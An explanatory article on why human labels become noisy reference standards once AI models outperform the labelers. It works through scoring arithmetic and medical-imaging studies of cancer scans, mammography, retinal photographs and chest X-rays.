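# Human labels as noise once AI models outperform the labelers

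## How a correct model can be marked wrong by its labelers

Supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples with answers attached, relies on human judgments called labels. A radiologist writes "cancer" or "no cancer" next to a scan, a mathematician marks a proof correct, or a paid rater picks the better of two chatbot replies. Engineers have long treated the labels of qualified people as the truth, training models to reproduce them and scoring models by how often they do. This does little harm while the model is less accurate than the labelers, but it fails once the model is more accurate. When the two disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, and over many disagreements the side with the higher error rate will have made most of the mistakes.

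In early 2025, a patient surnamed Fang went to a local hospital in Jiaxing, eastern China, with a persistent cough. His chest CT appeared normal. Days later the hospital phoned to say that an AI system had found a suspicious shadow on his pancreas, which nobody had ordered the scan to examine. Further tests confirmed a rare pancreatic tumor, and surgeons removed it that April, according to Xinhua's *AI in China spots cancers doctors might have missed* (2026).

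The system, PANDA, comes from DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, and its success in Fang's case was more than luck. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) compared PANDA with 33 radiologists on 291 scans, using surgical pathology or two years of follow-up to establish each patient's true status. For the most common pancreatic cancer, PANDA's detection rate was 34.1 percentage points higher than the average radiologist's, and its rate of correctly ruling the cancer out was 6.3 points higher.

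Suppose, though, that nobody had followed up the alert and "normal" had stayed on Fang's file. Training on that label would push the next model toward treating such a shadow as healthy tissue, and PANDA's correct alert would count as a false alarm in any test that used the label. For anyone deciding whether to call the patient back, the label would be one piece of evidence to weigh against the model's alert.

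Training and evaluating a model call for different standards of labeling. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, made this point about email, where the best filters erred on about 0.5% of messages and people asked to sort the same kind of mail erred on 3% to 7%. Cormack and Kołcz thought it reasonable to train a filter on users' labels, mistakes included, since a filter in real use has to learn from those anyway, but they objected to evaluating the filter with the same labels.

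### Truth, accuracy and agreement

A study's *reference standard* is whatever it treats as the truth when it scores people or models, such as a biopsy, a later diagnosis or another person's opinion. *True accuracy* is how often a labeler or model matches the actual fact, which people may never observe. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) call this "oracle accuracy" in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* and point out that many benchmarks have confused it with agreement with human labels.

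The phrase "human-level performance" can cause the same confusion. Andrew Ng's letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* uses the example of people checking photographs of phones for scratches. If the first inspector's labels are treated as the truth and a second inspector disagrees on 1 phone in 10, human-level performance is 90%. That figure measures how often the two inspectors agree, and it would be the same whichever of them was more accurate.

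*Inter-rater agreement* is how often two people give the same item the same label. Raw agreement looks impressive when one answer is much commoner than the other, so researchers often correct it for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement two people would reach by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Two radiologists who each call 10% of scans abnormal would agree on 82% of scans by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

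Labelers' mistakes can be random or shared. *Random error*, such as a slip or a lapse from fatigue, differs from person to person, and averaging many labels tends to cancel it. *Shared bias* leads labelers to make mistakes in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Two labelers have *independent errors* if, given the true answer, a mistake by one does not make the other more likely to be wrong. The same definition applies to a labeler and a model, and most of the arithmetic below depends on it.

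### What a better model scores

Take a set of yes/no questions, labels that are right with probability *h*, and a model that is right with probability *a*, with independent errors. The model earns a point when it and the label are both right, which happens with probability *ah*. It also earns one when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), because with only two possible answers two wrong ones must match. The expected score is therefore

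S = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

With labels that are 90% accurate, this gives:

| Model | True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the labelers, independent errors | 90% | 82% |
| Better | 95% | 86% |
| Much better | 99% | 89.2% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the labelers' answers, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

The perfect model loses ten points for being right where the labels are wrong, and the copyist gets full marks.

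If errors are independent, each extra point of true accuracy adds 2*h* − 1 points of score (0.8 here), so the gaps between models shrink but their ranking stays the same. Anyone who knows *h* can also calculate the true accuracy *a* from the score *S*, using *a* = (*S* + *h* − 1) / (2*h* − 1). A score of 86% against these labels means a true accuracy of 95%. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many noisy test items are worth one perfectly labeled item, and derives bounds on the true error rate when errors are not independent.

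Label errors can also rank models in the wrong order. On yes/no questions, the share of items on which a model and its labels disagree equals the model's error rate plus the labels' error rate, minus twice the share on which both are wrong. So for a given true accuracy, each mistake the model shares with the labelers raises its score. Cormack and Kołcz give an example from spam filtering. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter that truly errs on 0.5% of messages could have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. A filter that errs twice as often could have a measured rate anywhere from 5% to 7%, so it could score better than the more accurate filter.

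Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which 20% of patients have the disease and the reference test raises no false alarms but finds only half of the sick. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are sick and the reference test finds 100. A new test catches 80% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. It flags 160 of the 900 patients with a negative reference result. All 160 count as false alarms, but 80 are real cases that the reference test missed, so the new test appears to clear only 82.2% of the healthy. In a second version, the two tests tend to miss the same sick patients, and the new test appears to catch 96% of the sick when it really catches 80%.

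This problem matters little while a model is much less accurate than its labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. It estimates that its test labels are 97.1% accurate and notes that a score much above this "would mean agreeing with labeller error". Its best model scores 86.13%, so better labels would not yet help it much.

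### One label against one answer

A doctor with two conflicting readings of one scan has to decide about that scan, but a test score is an average over many items. To work out which reading is more likely to be right, the doctor can start from the model's confidence. This is useful only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right.

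Suppose a well-calibrated model is 95% sure of its answer to a yes/no question, and an expert disagrees. The expert is right 85% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and makes errors independently of the model. Across 10,000 answers given with 95% confidence, the model is right in 9,500, and the expert wrongly disagrees with 15% of those, or 1,425. The model is wrong in the other 500, and the expert rightly disagrees with 85% of those, or 425. The model is therefore right in 1,425 of the 1,850 disagreements, so it should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 95% to about 77%.

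If the model is only 80% sure at the start, the same calculation gives 1,200 out of 2,900, or about 41%, so it should switch. The threshold is the expert's own accuracy, so the model should keep its answer against this expert if it is more than 85% sure and switch if it is less sure.

A model's answer in a particular case can deserve far less confidence than its overall accuracy suggests. At a hospital in Ningbo, the AI tool PANDA analyzed more than 180,000 scans and raised alerts on about 1,400. Doctors decided that only about 300 of the alerts needed follow-up (Wang, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*). Pancreatic cancer is rare enough that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than cancers, so a radiologist who doubts a given alert will often be right.

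Calling the expert's label "noise" is therefore a little misleading. It lowered the probability that the first model's answer was right from 95% to 77%, and agreement would have raised it to 99%. Several such labels together can be stronger evidence than the model's answer. If three labelers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right whenever all three are (0.85³, or 61.4%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 32.5%), which comes to about 94%. If all three contradict the model that was 95% sure, the probability that its answer is right falls to about 9%. Something similar happened in the making of *TamilEOT*, where one listener's verdicts on 197 clips were used to check the other labels. On three clips, all seven labelers contradicted the listener in the same direction, and a second listening showed that the seven were right.

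Real labelers are seldom fully independent, however. In tables published by Cormack and Kołcz, 80,476 emails have two labels from volunteers on the web and a more careful label from the organizers of a spam-filtering competition. Each set of volunteer labels differed from the careful one on about 5,500 messages. If the volunteers' errors had been independent, both labels would have been wrong on roughly 460 messages, but both differed from the careful label on 1,467. A few hundred of these could be errors in the careful labels, which would still leave well over 460. Some messages mislead most people in the same way. In the extreme case, where three labelers are each right 85% of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 85% of the time, so the second and third labels add nothing. Methods for inferring the correct label from several labelers have to account for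 shared errors.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Contrary to a common belief in machine learning, a model can agree with people more than people agree with each other, so inter-rater agreement does not cap what a model can achieve. On a binary task, two labelers who are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect model agrees with each of them 90% of the time, because only that labeler's mistakes cause disagreement.

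Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, even when it learns only from their noisy labels. They simulated two annotators who labeled items yes or no at random, with the chance of a "yes" rising smoothly with a single number attached to each item. Each annotator labeled half of a 1,000-item training set, a simple statistical model learned from the pooled labels, and both annotators then labeled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other on F1, a measure that balances missed positives against false ones, while the model scored 0.67 against them. On kappa, the annotators scored 0.16 and the model about 0.35. The model scored higher because it had learned which answer was likelier for each item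 and gave that answer every time, without the annotators' random variation.

Richie and colleagues then gave the two annotators different thresholds for saying yes. The model's lead over human agreement grew, because the model settled on a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In some settings, the lead disappeared when the model couldn't see a second number that the annotators were using. Richie and colleagues suspect that the belief that models can't exceed human agreement lasted because older models usually fell short of it, since they lacked so much of what people could see. But a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen had already found 20 real systems, in six papers, that exceeded human agreement.

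Low agreement among experts limits how much a test can reveal. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers tests that use the majority vote of experts as the reference standard. Another expert's expected score on such a test is the chance that an expert sides with the majority. Where experts split 60 to 40, that expert should score about 60%, barely better than a coin flip, and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on 80 or more items out of 100. The theory fitted a set of chest X-rays well. Three radiologists who had not voted matched the majority of five colleagues 95% of the time where the five were unanimous and 63% of the time where they had split three to two. On the contested X-rays, a weak model and a good radiologist can look equally skilled, and a model that had learned to predict the vote could outscore both,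 whether or not the vote was right.

The idea that a formula might judge better than experts is older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas matched or beat the clinicians in every one. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited an analysis of 136 studies, of which no more than 5 percent favored the clinician. Xu and colleagues cite Goldberg's 1970 finding that a formula fitted to experts' own predictions, with no access to the real outcomes, could still predict new cases better than the experts did. A likely reason is that the formula applied the experts' rule more consistently than the experts did.

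## Cancer scans checked against biopsies and later diagnoses

Cancer imaging allows an unusually clean comparison of people with models, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis can serve as the reference standard. Researchers can then treat the radiologist's reading as a prediction and score it the same way as the model's.

### The PI-CAI study of prostate MRI

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system against 62 radiologists at finding clinically significant prostate cancer, defined as a tumor in Gleason grade group 2 or higher. Pathologists assign grade groups from 1 to 5 based on how dangerous a tumor looks under the microscope. Grade group 1 tumors are low-risk, and finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

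The team collected 10,207 scans of 9,129 men from hospitals in the Netherlands and Norway. It used about nine-tenths of them to train and tune the AI and kept 1,000 for testing. The radiologists, who worked in 20 countries and had a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI, read 400 of the test scans. They scored each one from 1 to 5 on PI-RADS, the standard scale for how strongly a scan suggests significant cancer. Pathology and at least three years of follow-up determined which men had significant cancer, and 133 of the 400 did.

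The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the scan of a randomly chosen man with significant cancer gets a higher suspicion score than the scan of a randomly chosen man without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AI reached 0.91 and the radiologists 0.86, so the AI ranked about 9 in 100 such pairs wrongly and the radiologists about 14.

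To decide from a ranking whom to biopsy, doctors need a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a cut-off catches, and specificity is the share of cancer-free patients that it clears. At the usual cut-off, a PI-RADS score of 3, the radiologists had an average sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 57.7%. At the same sensitivity, the AI raised 50.4% fewer false alarms, or about 56 instead of about 113 among the 267 men without significant cancer.

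The same readings give a reason not to replace biopsy results with a vote of radiologists. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, calculated that pairs of the 62 radiologists agreed on 73.4% of scans, while a single radiologist agreed with the reference diagnosis on 68.6%. For men without significant cancer, a radiologist was right 58.1% of the time. If errors were independent, two radiologists would agree on about 51% of these men, but they agreed on 65.8%. Radiologists tend to raise false alarms on the same scans, so a majority vote would repeat many of them.

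PI-CAI also compared the AI with the hospitals' original readings of all 1,000 test scans. At a sensitivity of 96.1%, their specificities were nearly identical, 68.9% for the AI and 69.0% for the hospitals. The hospital radiologists knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues, which probably helped. The scoring also favored them, because their readings had influenced who got a biopsy, so a cancer they missed counted against them only if it was found during follow-up.

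AI has also outperformed radiologists reading scans for a study in pancreatic cancer. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer* describes a study with the same design as the prostate study, in which 68 radiologists read CT scans of 391 patients and the correct diagnosis again came from tissue and at least three years of follow-up. The AI's AUROC was 0.92, higher than the radiologists', according to EMJ's *AI Outperforms Radiologists in Pancreatic Cancer Detection*.

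### A wider test with fewer biopsies

In October 2026, Saha's group published results for a successor system, tested on men from three trials across several continents. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reported AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.89. In PRIME, a trial of men with suspected cancer, the AI matched the standard-of-care diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 67.4% for unassisted radiologists. In a British screening trial, the figures were 87.7% and 72.8%.

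These gaps look larger than PI-CAI's, but they are much weaker evidence that the AI is more often right. About 33% of the men in PRIME, and 59% and 67% of those in the two screening trials, had neither a biopsy nor follow-up because their scans had looked clear. Their diagnosis was the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. In their protocol, Saha and colleagues therefore asked only whether the AI would agree with the standard diagnosis about as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, instead of making accuracy the main measure.

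The protocol calculates the radiologists' figure of 67.5% from the PI-CAI readers' results rather than from new readings of these scans. It takes those readers' agreement with the diagnosis, 89.5% for men with cancer and 58.1% for men without, and weights it for a group in which 30% have cancer. The cut-offs also differ. The radiologists' cut-off of PI-RADS 3 accepts many false alarms in order to miss few cancers, while the AI's cut-off balanced the two kinds of error. In a simulation in the protocol, an AI with an AUROC of 0.90 agrees with the truth in 82.5% of cases at a balanced cut-off, but in only 68.5% at the radiologists' specificity. Much of the 15-point gap in PRIME could therefore come from the different cut-offs.

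Saha's group concluded that the AI was comparable to standard care. *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat* (van den Elsen, 2026) likewise reported that it did as well as an average radiologist, with results that varied by hospital. At a stricter cut-off in the Stockholm screening trial, the AI found about 26% more high-grade cancers but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the British trial, it cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19% and found a similar number of significant cancers.

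Radiologists outperform AI in some other studies. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* compared a commercial program with radiologists on 252 British patients and found an AUROC of 0.95 for the radiologists and 0.91 for the AI. However, the study assumed that every man with a clear scan and no biopsy was free of cancer, so a radiologist's all-clear was counted as correct whenever it meant that no biopsy followed.

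*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* avoided this problem by including only men who had a biopsy, 959 in all. The radiologists caught 96.0% of significant cancers and the AI 91.3%, but the AI cleared 37.2% of the men without significant cancer, compared with 20.9% for the radiologists. The difference between their AUROCs could be due to chance, so the radiologists seem to have been more cautious rather than more skilled. Radiologists may be better at finding individual lesions, though. A review by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy*, reports a sensitivity for individual lesions of 93% for radiologists and 80% for AI. A system can be good at identifying men who have cancer and still miss one of several tumors, which matters when a doctor is deciding where to take the biopsy.

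### Breast screening and the MASAI trial

In many European screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. Clear results aren't followed up with a biopsy, so researchers check them by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers.

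MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

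| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presented the result as fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the group without it. That difference could easily be chance, because the trial's estimate ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. The result was still enough to establish that AI support was not substantially worse.

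The gain in sensitivity is firmer, but the measure leaves out missed cancers that did not come to light during two years of follow-up. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years, interval cancers should also have fallen by about 75. Most of the extra cancers were probably slower ones that would have appeared later, or never. Screening is meant to find cancers early, and the expert panel took it as a sign of real benefit that most of the extra tumors were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the standard group presumably had similar slow cancers that its radiologists missed, so its true sensitivity was probably below 73.8%.

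MASAI compared radiologists with radiologists helped by AI, so it didn't measure how accurate the AI is alone. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, comes closer to measuring this. In about 45% of interval cancers, the AI gave its top score to the earlier screening exam, where human readers had missed the cancer. Many healthy women also get a top score, so it isn't a diagnosis, but in these cases it was a better indication of cancer than the label on file.

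### Leaving low-risk scans to the AI

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further and let AI clear some scans that no radiologist read. Radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The abstract on the French cancer website cancer.fr reports that their workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, also rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit allowed. With digital breast tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that builds up a layered image, neither detection nor recalls changed much.

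*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. Sending radiologists only the examinations that AI rated high-risk could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The 2.7% covers only cancers that human readers had found. Once a clinic's radiologists stop reading low-risk scans, the clinic has no human labels for them, and interval cancers become the main evidence of what the AI missed.

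Similar triage may be possible for prostate MRI. *Evaluating an AI-driven triaging workflow for MRI-based clinically significant prostate cancer diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on the 400 PI-CAI scans, letting the AI decide only where it was highly confident. The AI decided 195 scans, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 94.7% each.

### How biopsies and follow-up can be wrong

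*Verification bias* arises when the reading that researchers want to check affects which patients get the definitive test. Doctors mostly biopsy men whose scans look suspicious, so a cancer that the radiologist overlooks may never be confirmed, and a model that flags it is then counted as raising a false alarm. PANDA's alert about Fang would have been counted that way if nobody had followed it up. Saha and colleagues expected this bias to make the routine readings in their later study appear to catch nearly 100% of cancers.

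They planned to correct for this by filling in the missing diagnoses statistically. They assumed that 3% of men with a clear scan have significant cancer and adjusted this for each man's age and blood level of PSA, a protein that prostate tumors can raise. They would then draw a possible diagnosis for each man 100 times and average the results. In the Stockholm trial, 765 men lacked verification, so 3% means about 23 hidden cancers. Wu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found significant cancer in 5% to 6% of men with clear scans, which would mean about 40. That rate may be too high for the unverified men, since doctors who biopsy a man despite a clear scan often have another reason for concern.

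Another remedy is to test patients whom the radiologists have cleared. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI identified women with negative mammograms who were at high risk of breast cancer. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who then had an MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of what the trial called "early detection failure". In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers reviewed scans that the AI had flagged but the original readers had cleared. This review finds fewer missed cancers than testing everyone the AI flags, since a woman gets further tests only if the senior readers see something suspicious.

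Even a biopsy can miss cancer, because the needle takes only small samples. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which sampling only the suspicious area would have missed 17% of significant prostate cancers. In an analysis of such misses, 51.2% came from poor targeting, 40.5% from tumors invisible on MRI and 7.1% from the radiologist overlooking something. When the needle misses a tumor that was visible on the scan, the tissue label wrongly contradicts a correct reading.

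Pathologists also disagree about grades. When they disagree between grade groups 1 and 2, the grade chosen determines whether a flagged scan counts as a success or a false alarm. Two biopsies of the same tumor can also give different grades, and Saha and colleagues then used the higher one. If surgeons had removed the prostate, they used the grade from the whole organ instead.

Follow-up can mislabel scans in two ways: a slow cancer may stay hidden until the study is over, so its scan counts as healthy, or a fast one may start growing after the scan, so a correct all-clear counts as a miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even though the radiologists knew a cancer had followed, they found visible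 signs of it in only 37 of the women's mammograms and none in the other 82.

### Training on outcomes

A later diagnosis can replace the radiologist's label in training. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* used 129,385 screening examinations from one Norwegian hospital, with 739 cancers found at screening and 208 interval cancers. A model trained on the radiologists' decisions would learn to treat the 208 interval cancers, 22% of all cancers in the set, as healthy. Training on the later diagnosis turns them into examples of cancer. Some of these mammograms may contain signs too faint for any radiologist to label, and a model could learn from those. Others were taken before there was anything to see, and labeling them as cancer adds noise.

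A radiologist can label a scan on the day it is taken, but outcomes can take years to collect. The Norwegian hospital needed eleven years of screening to accumulate fewer than 1,000 cancers, and *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. To treat a scan as a confirmed negative, the Norwegian study also required two further clear screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

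Outcome data can also repeat radiologists' mistakes, because a tumor that nobody suspected and that was never diagnosed stays labeled as healthy tissue in the training data. Many other findings never get an outcome, because no doctor would do a biopsy to find out whether a faint shadow on a chest X-ray is a mild infection. For those, researchers usually use the opinion of a panel of radiologists.

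## Scans whose reference standard is other radiologists

Panels of doctors also set the reference standard for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Doctors grade a photograph of the retina as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease, and no biopsy or later event can show whether "moderate" was the right grade. Patients with moderate or worse disease need closer follow-up, and doctors call their disease *referable*.

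### Grading retinal photographs

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google trained a model on 128,175 retinal photographs and tested it against the majority vote of seven or eight ophthalmologists. Its AUROC was 0.991 on the larger of two test sets. Any two of the ophthalmologists agreed on about 96% of the photographs in that set, mostly because so many of the eyes were healthy. All eight agreed on only 19.6% of the photographs in which the majority saw referable disease.

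Gulshan and colleagues warned that the model might do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would overlook. Their test couldn't show whether it did, because the ophthalmologists' majority vote would have recorded those eyes as healthy. They also found that using fewer grades per photograph made little difference in the training set but did harm in the set they used to tune and measure the model, much as Cormack and Kołcz had argued about spam.

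Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, replaced the majority vote with *adjudication*, in which labelers settle their disagreements by discussion. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. They found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. Their majority vote before the discussion had missed 25 of these and had recorded no disease in 22 of the 25.

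Against the adjudicated grades, the various readers detected moderate or worse disease as follows:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single retina specialists | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Single general ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Model | 97.1% | 92.3% |

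The model missed 6 of the 210 photographs but raised 123 false alarms, because Krause and colleagues had set its cut-off low, as a screening program would. Across all five grades, it agreed with the panel about as well as a single ophthalmologist did.

Adjudication corrected some mistakes that several graders shared. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the panel's. In 69 cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are the earliest sign of the disease. Another 39 involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens, which can look like microaneurysms. The same speck of dust appears in many photographs and can fool several graders at once.

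When Krause and colleagues gave their model sharper images, its AUROC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but only by about 1% against the majority vote. This is probably because the sharper images let the model find microaneurysms that the voters had missed, which counted as errors against the majority vote. Adjudication is slow and expensive, but they needed it for only 0.22% of their development images, the ones they used for tuning.

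However, discussion can correct a mistake only if at least one specialist avoided it. If all three overlooked the same faint sign, the photograph was never discussed and "no disease" became the reference grade. Their unanimous mistakes therefore cannot appear in the figures, which makes it less reassuring that the specialists' majority did about as well as three readers with independent errors would have done (88.1% against a predicted 86.7%). The three specialists also helped set the grades they were scored against, which somewhat inflates their own results.

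The panel also found that the official definitions did not always determine a grade. For instance, a photograph with numerous hemorrhages could count as moderate or severe disease. The panel members agreed on sharper definitions and later said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice. A doctor who follows the official definitions can therefore disagree with the panel without having overlooked anything.

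A larger comparison checked the routine graders in Thailand's national screening program against a panel of international retina specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that, on 25,326 photographs, the model detected referable disease with 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity, while the graders had 74% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If the panel's grades are roughly right, a new model trained on the program's routine labels would have learned to miss about a quarter of the referable eyes.

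Doctors disagree even more when they outline a finding than when they name it. In *ReticularNet*, four ophthalmologists traced a type of retinal deposit on the same images. The Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap of two outlines from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), averaged between 0.02 and 0.19 for pairs of these ophthalmologists. Three of the four matched the model's outlines better than their colleagues', but that overlap was still only about 0.2. Because the outlines vary this much, a single doctor's outline is a poor reference standard.

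### Adjudicating chest X-rays

Google researchers later adjudicated chest X-rays. In *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019) trained models to find collapsed lungs, nodules or masses, fractures, and airspace opacities, which are hazy areas that can mean infection or fluid. Three radiologists read each test image alone. According to Google Cloud's description of the data, if they disagreed, they reread the image for up to five rounds, seeing one another's anonymous labels and notes, and a majority vote settled the few images still in dispute. Consensus rose from about 41% after the first reading to almost 97%, according to Radiology Today's *AI Improves Chest X-Ray Interpretation*.

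Agreement rose, but it is harder to say how much accuracy rose with it. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, give one reason to think it did: the discussion often preserved a difficult finding that only one radiologist had spotted at first, and that a majority vote would have discarded. But the radiologists saw only the image, the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray beam, so they could not check their conclusion against a CT scan or the patient's history. Hiding names keeps a junior radiologist from deferring to a famous one, but a radiologist may still give way on seeing that the other two disagree.

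Four radiologists outside the panel also read the test images, and the models did about as well as them. On some images, the model agreed with the panel about a finding that all four had missed. Steiner and Shetty note that the radiologists also caught things that the model consistently missed.

The accuracy needed to match a radiologist varied considerably with the images. The same radiologists caught about 79% of collapsed lungs in a public American collection but only 52% in images from a group of Indian hospitals. The model's AUROC for nodules and masses was 0.91 on the American images and 0.72 on the Indian ones.

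### When the reader under test helps set the truth

A reference standard made of opinions is circular if it includes the opinion being tested. Ndiaye and colleagues compared a commercial AI program with 11 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of 40 dogs and 10 cats, and concluded that the program did almost as well as the best of the radiologists. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) object in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* that the study took the truth for each finding to be the majority opinion of the readers, who included the AI and, on average, fewer than six radiologists per case.

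Suppose five readers vote on yes/no findings so obscure that all five are guessing, and each reader is scored against the majority vote. For any one reader, the other four split two against two in 6 cases out of 16, and that reader's vote then decides the majority and is automatically "correct". In the remaining cases, the reader matches the majority half the time. Someone who knows nothing about these findings would therefore score 69%.

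In Ndiaye and colleagues' study, the AI's and the radiologists' readings both counted toward the reference standard, so both benefited. Removing only the AI's vote would have favored the radiologists. Majkowska and colleagues used a cleaner solution, a panel that included nobody being scored.

Joslyn and colleagues raise other problems that make the headline result hard to trust. By the readers' consensus, 84% of the findings were normal, so a program that called everything normal would have been 84% accurate, and one radiologist did not do significantly better than that. The AI caught only 69% of the abnormal findings. The scoring also counted clinically insignificant abnormalities as abnormal, so radiologists, who often leave these out of their reports on purpose, appeared to have missed them.

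### Where radiologists still did better

A separate panel removes the circularity but can still favor the radiologists being tested, because they and the panelists have had similar training and may share mistakes. When radiologists outperform a model against such a panel, their lead should therefore be discounted somewhat. Several of the leads are large, however, and are evidence against any general claim that models have overtaken radiologists.

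A Danish study by Louis Plesner and colleagues compared four commercial AI tools with the reports of 72 radiologists on 2,040 chest X-rays. According to *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the tools found about as much disease as the radiologists but raised more false alarms. When a radiologist reported a collapsed lung, the report was right 96% of the time, compared with 56% to 86% for the tools. For airspace disease, at least half of the tools' alerts were false.

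All four tools mistook a skin fold for a collapsed lung in one patient and scarring for airspace disease in another. The radiologists had an advantage because they were writing reports for patients' care and could use the patients' histories and earlier images. The tools also belong to an older generation of AI.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial program on 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. Two senior pediatric radiologists, who had the clinical details and any earlier X-rays, set the reference standard by consensus. Seven other radiologists read the images without that information. Their average accuracy was 83.4% per examination, and the program's was 74.8%.

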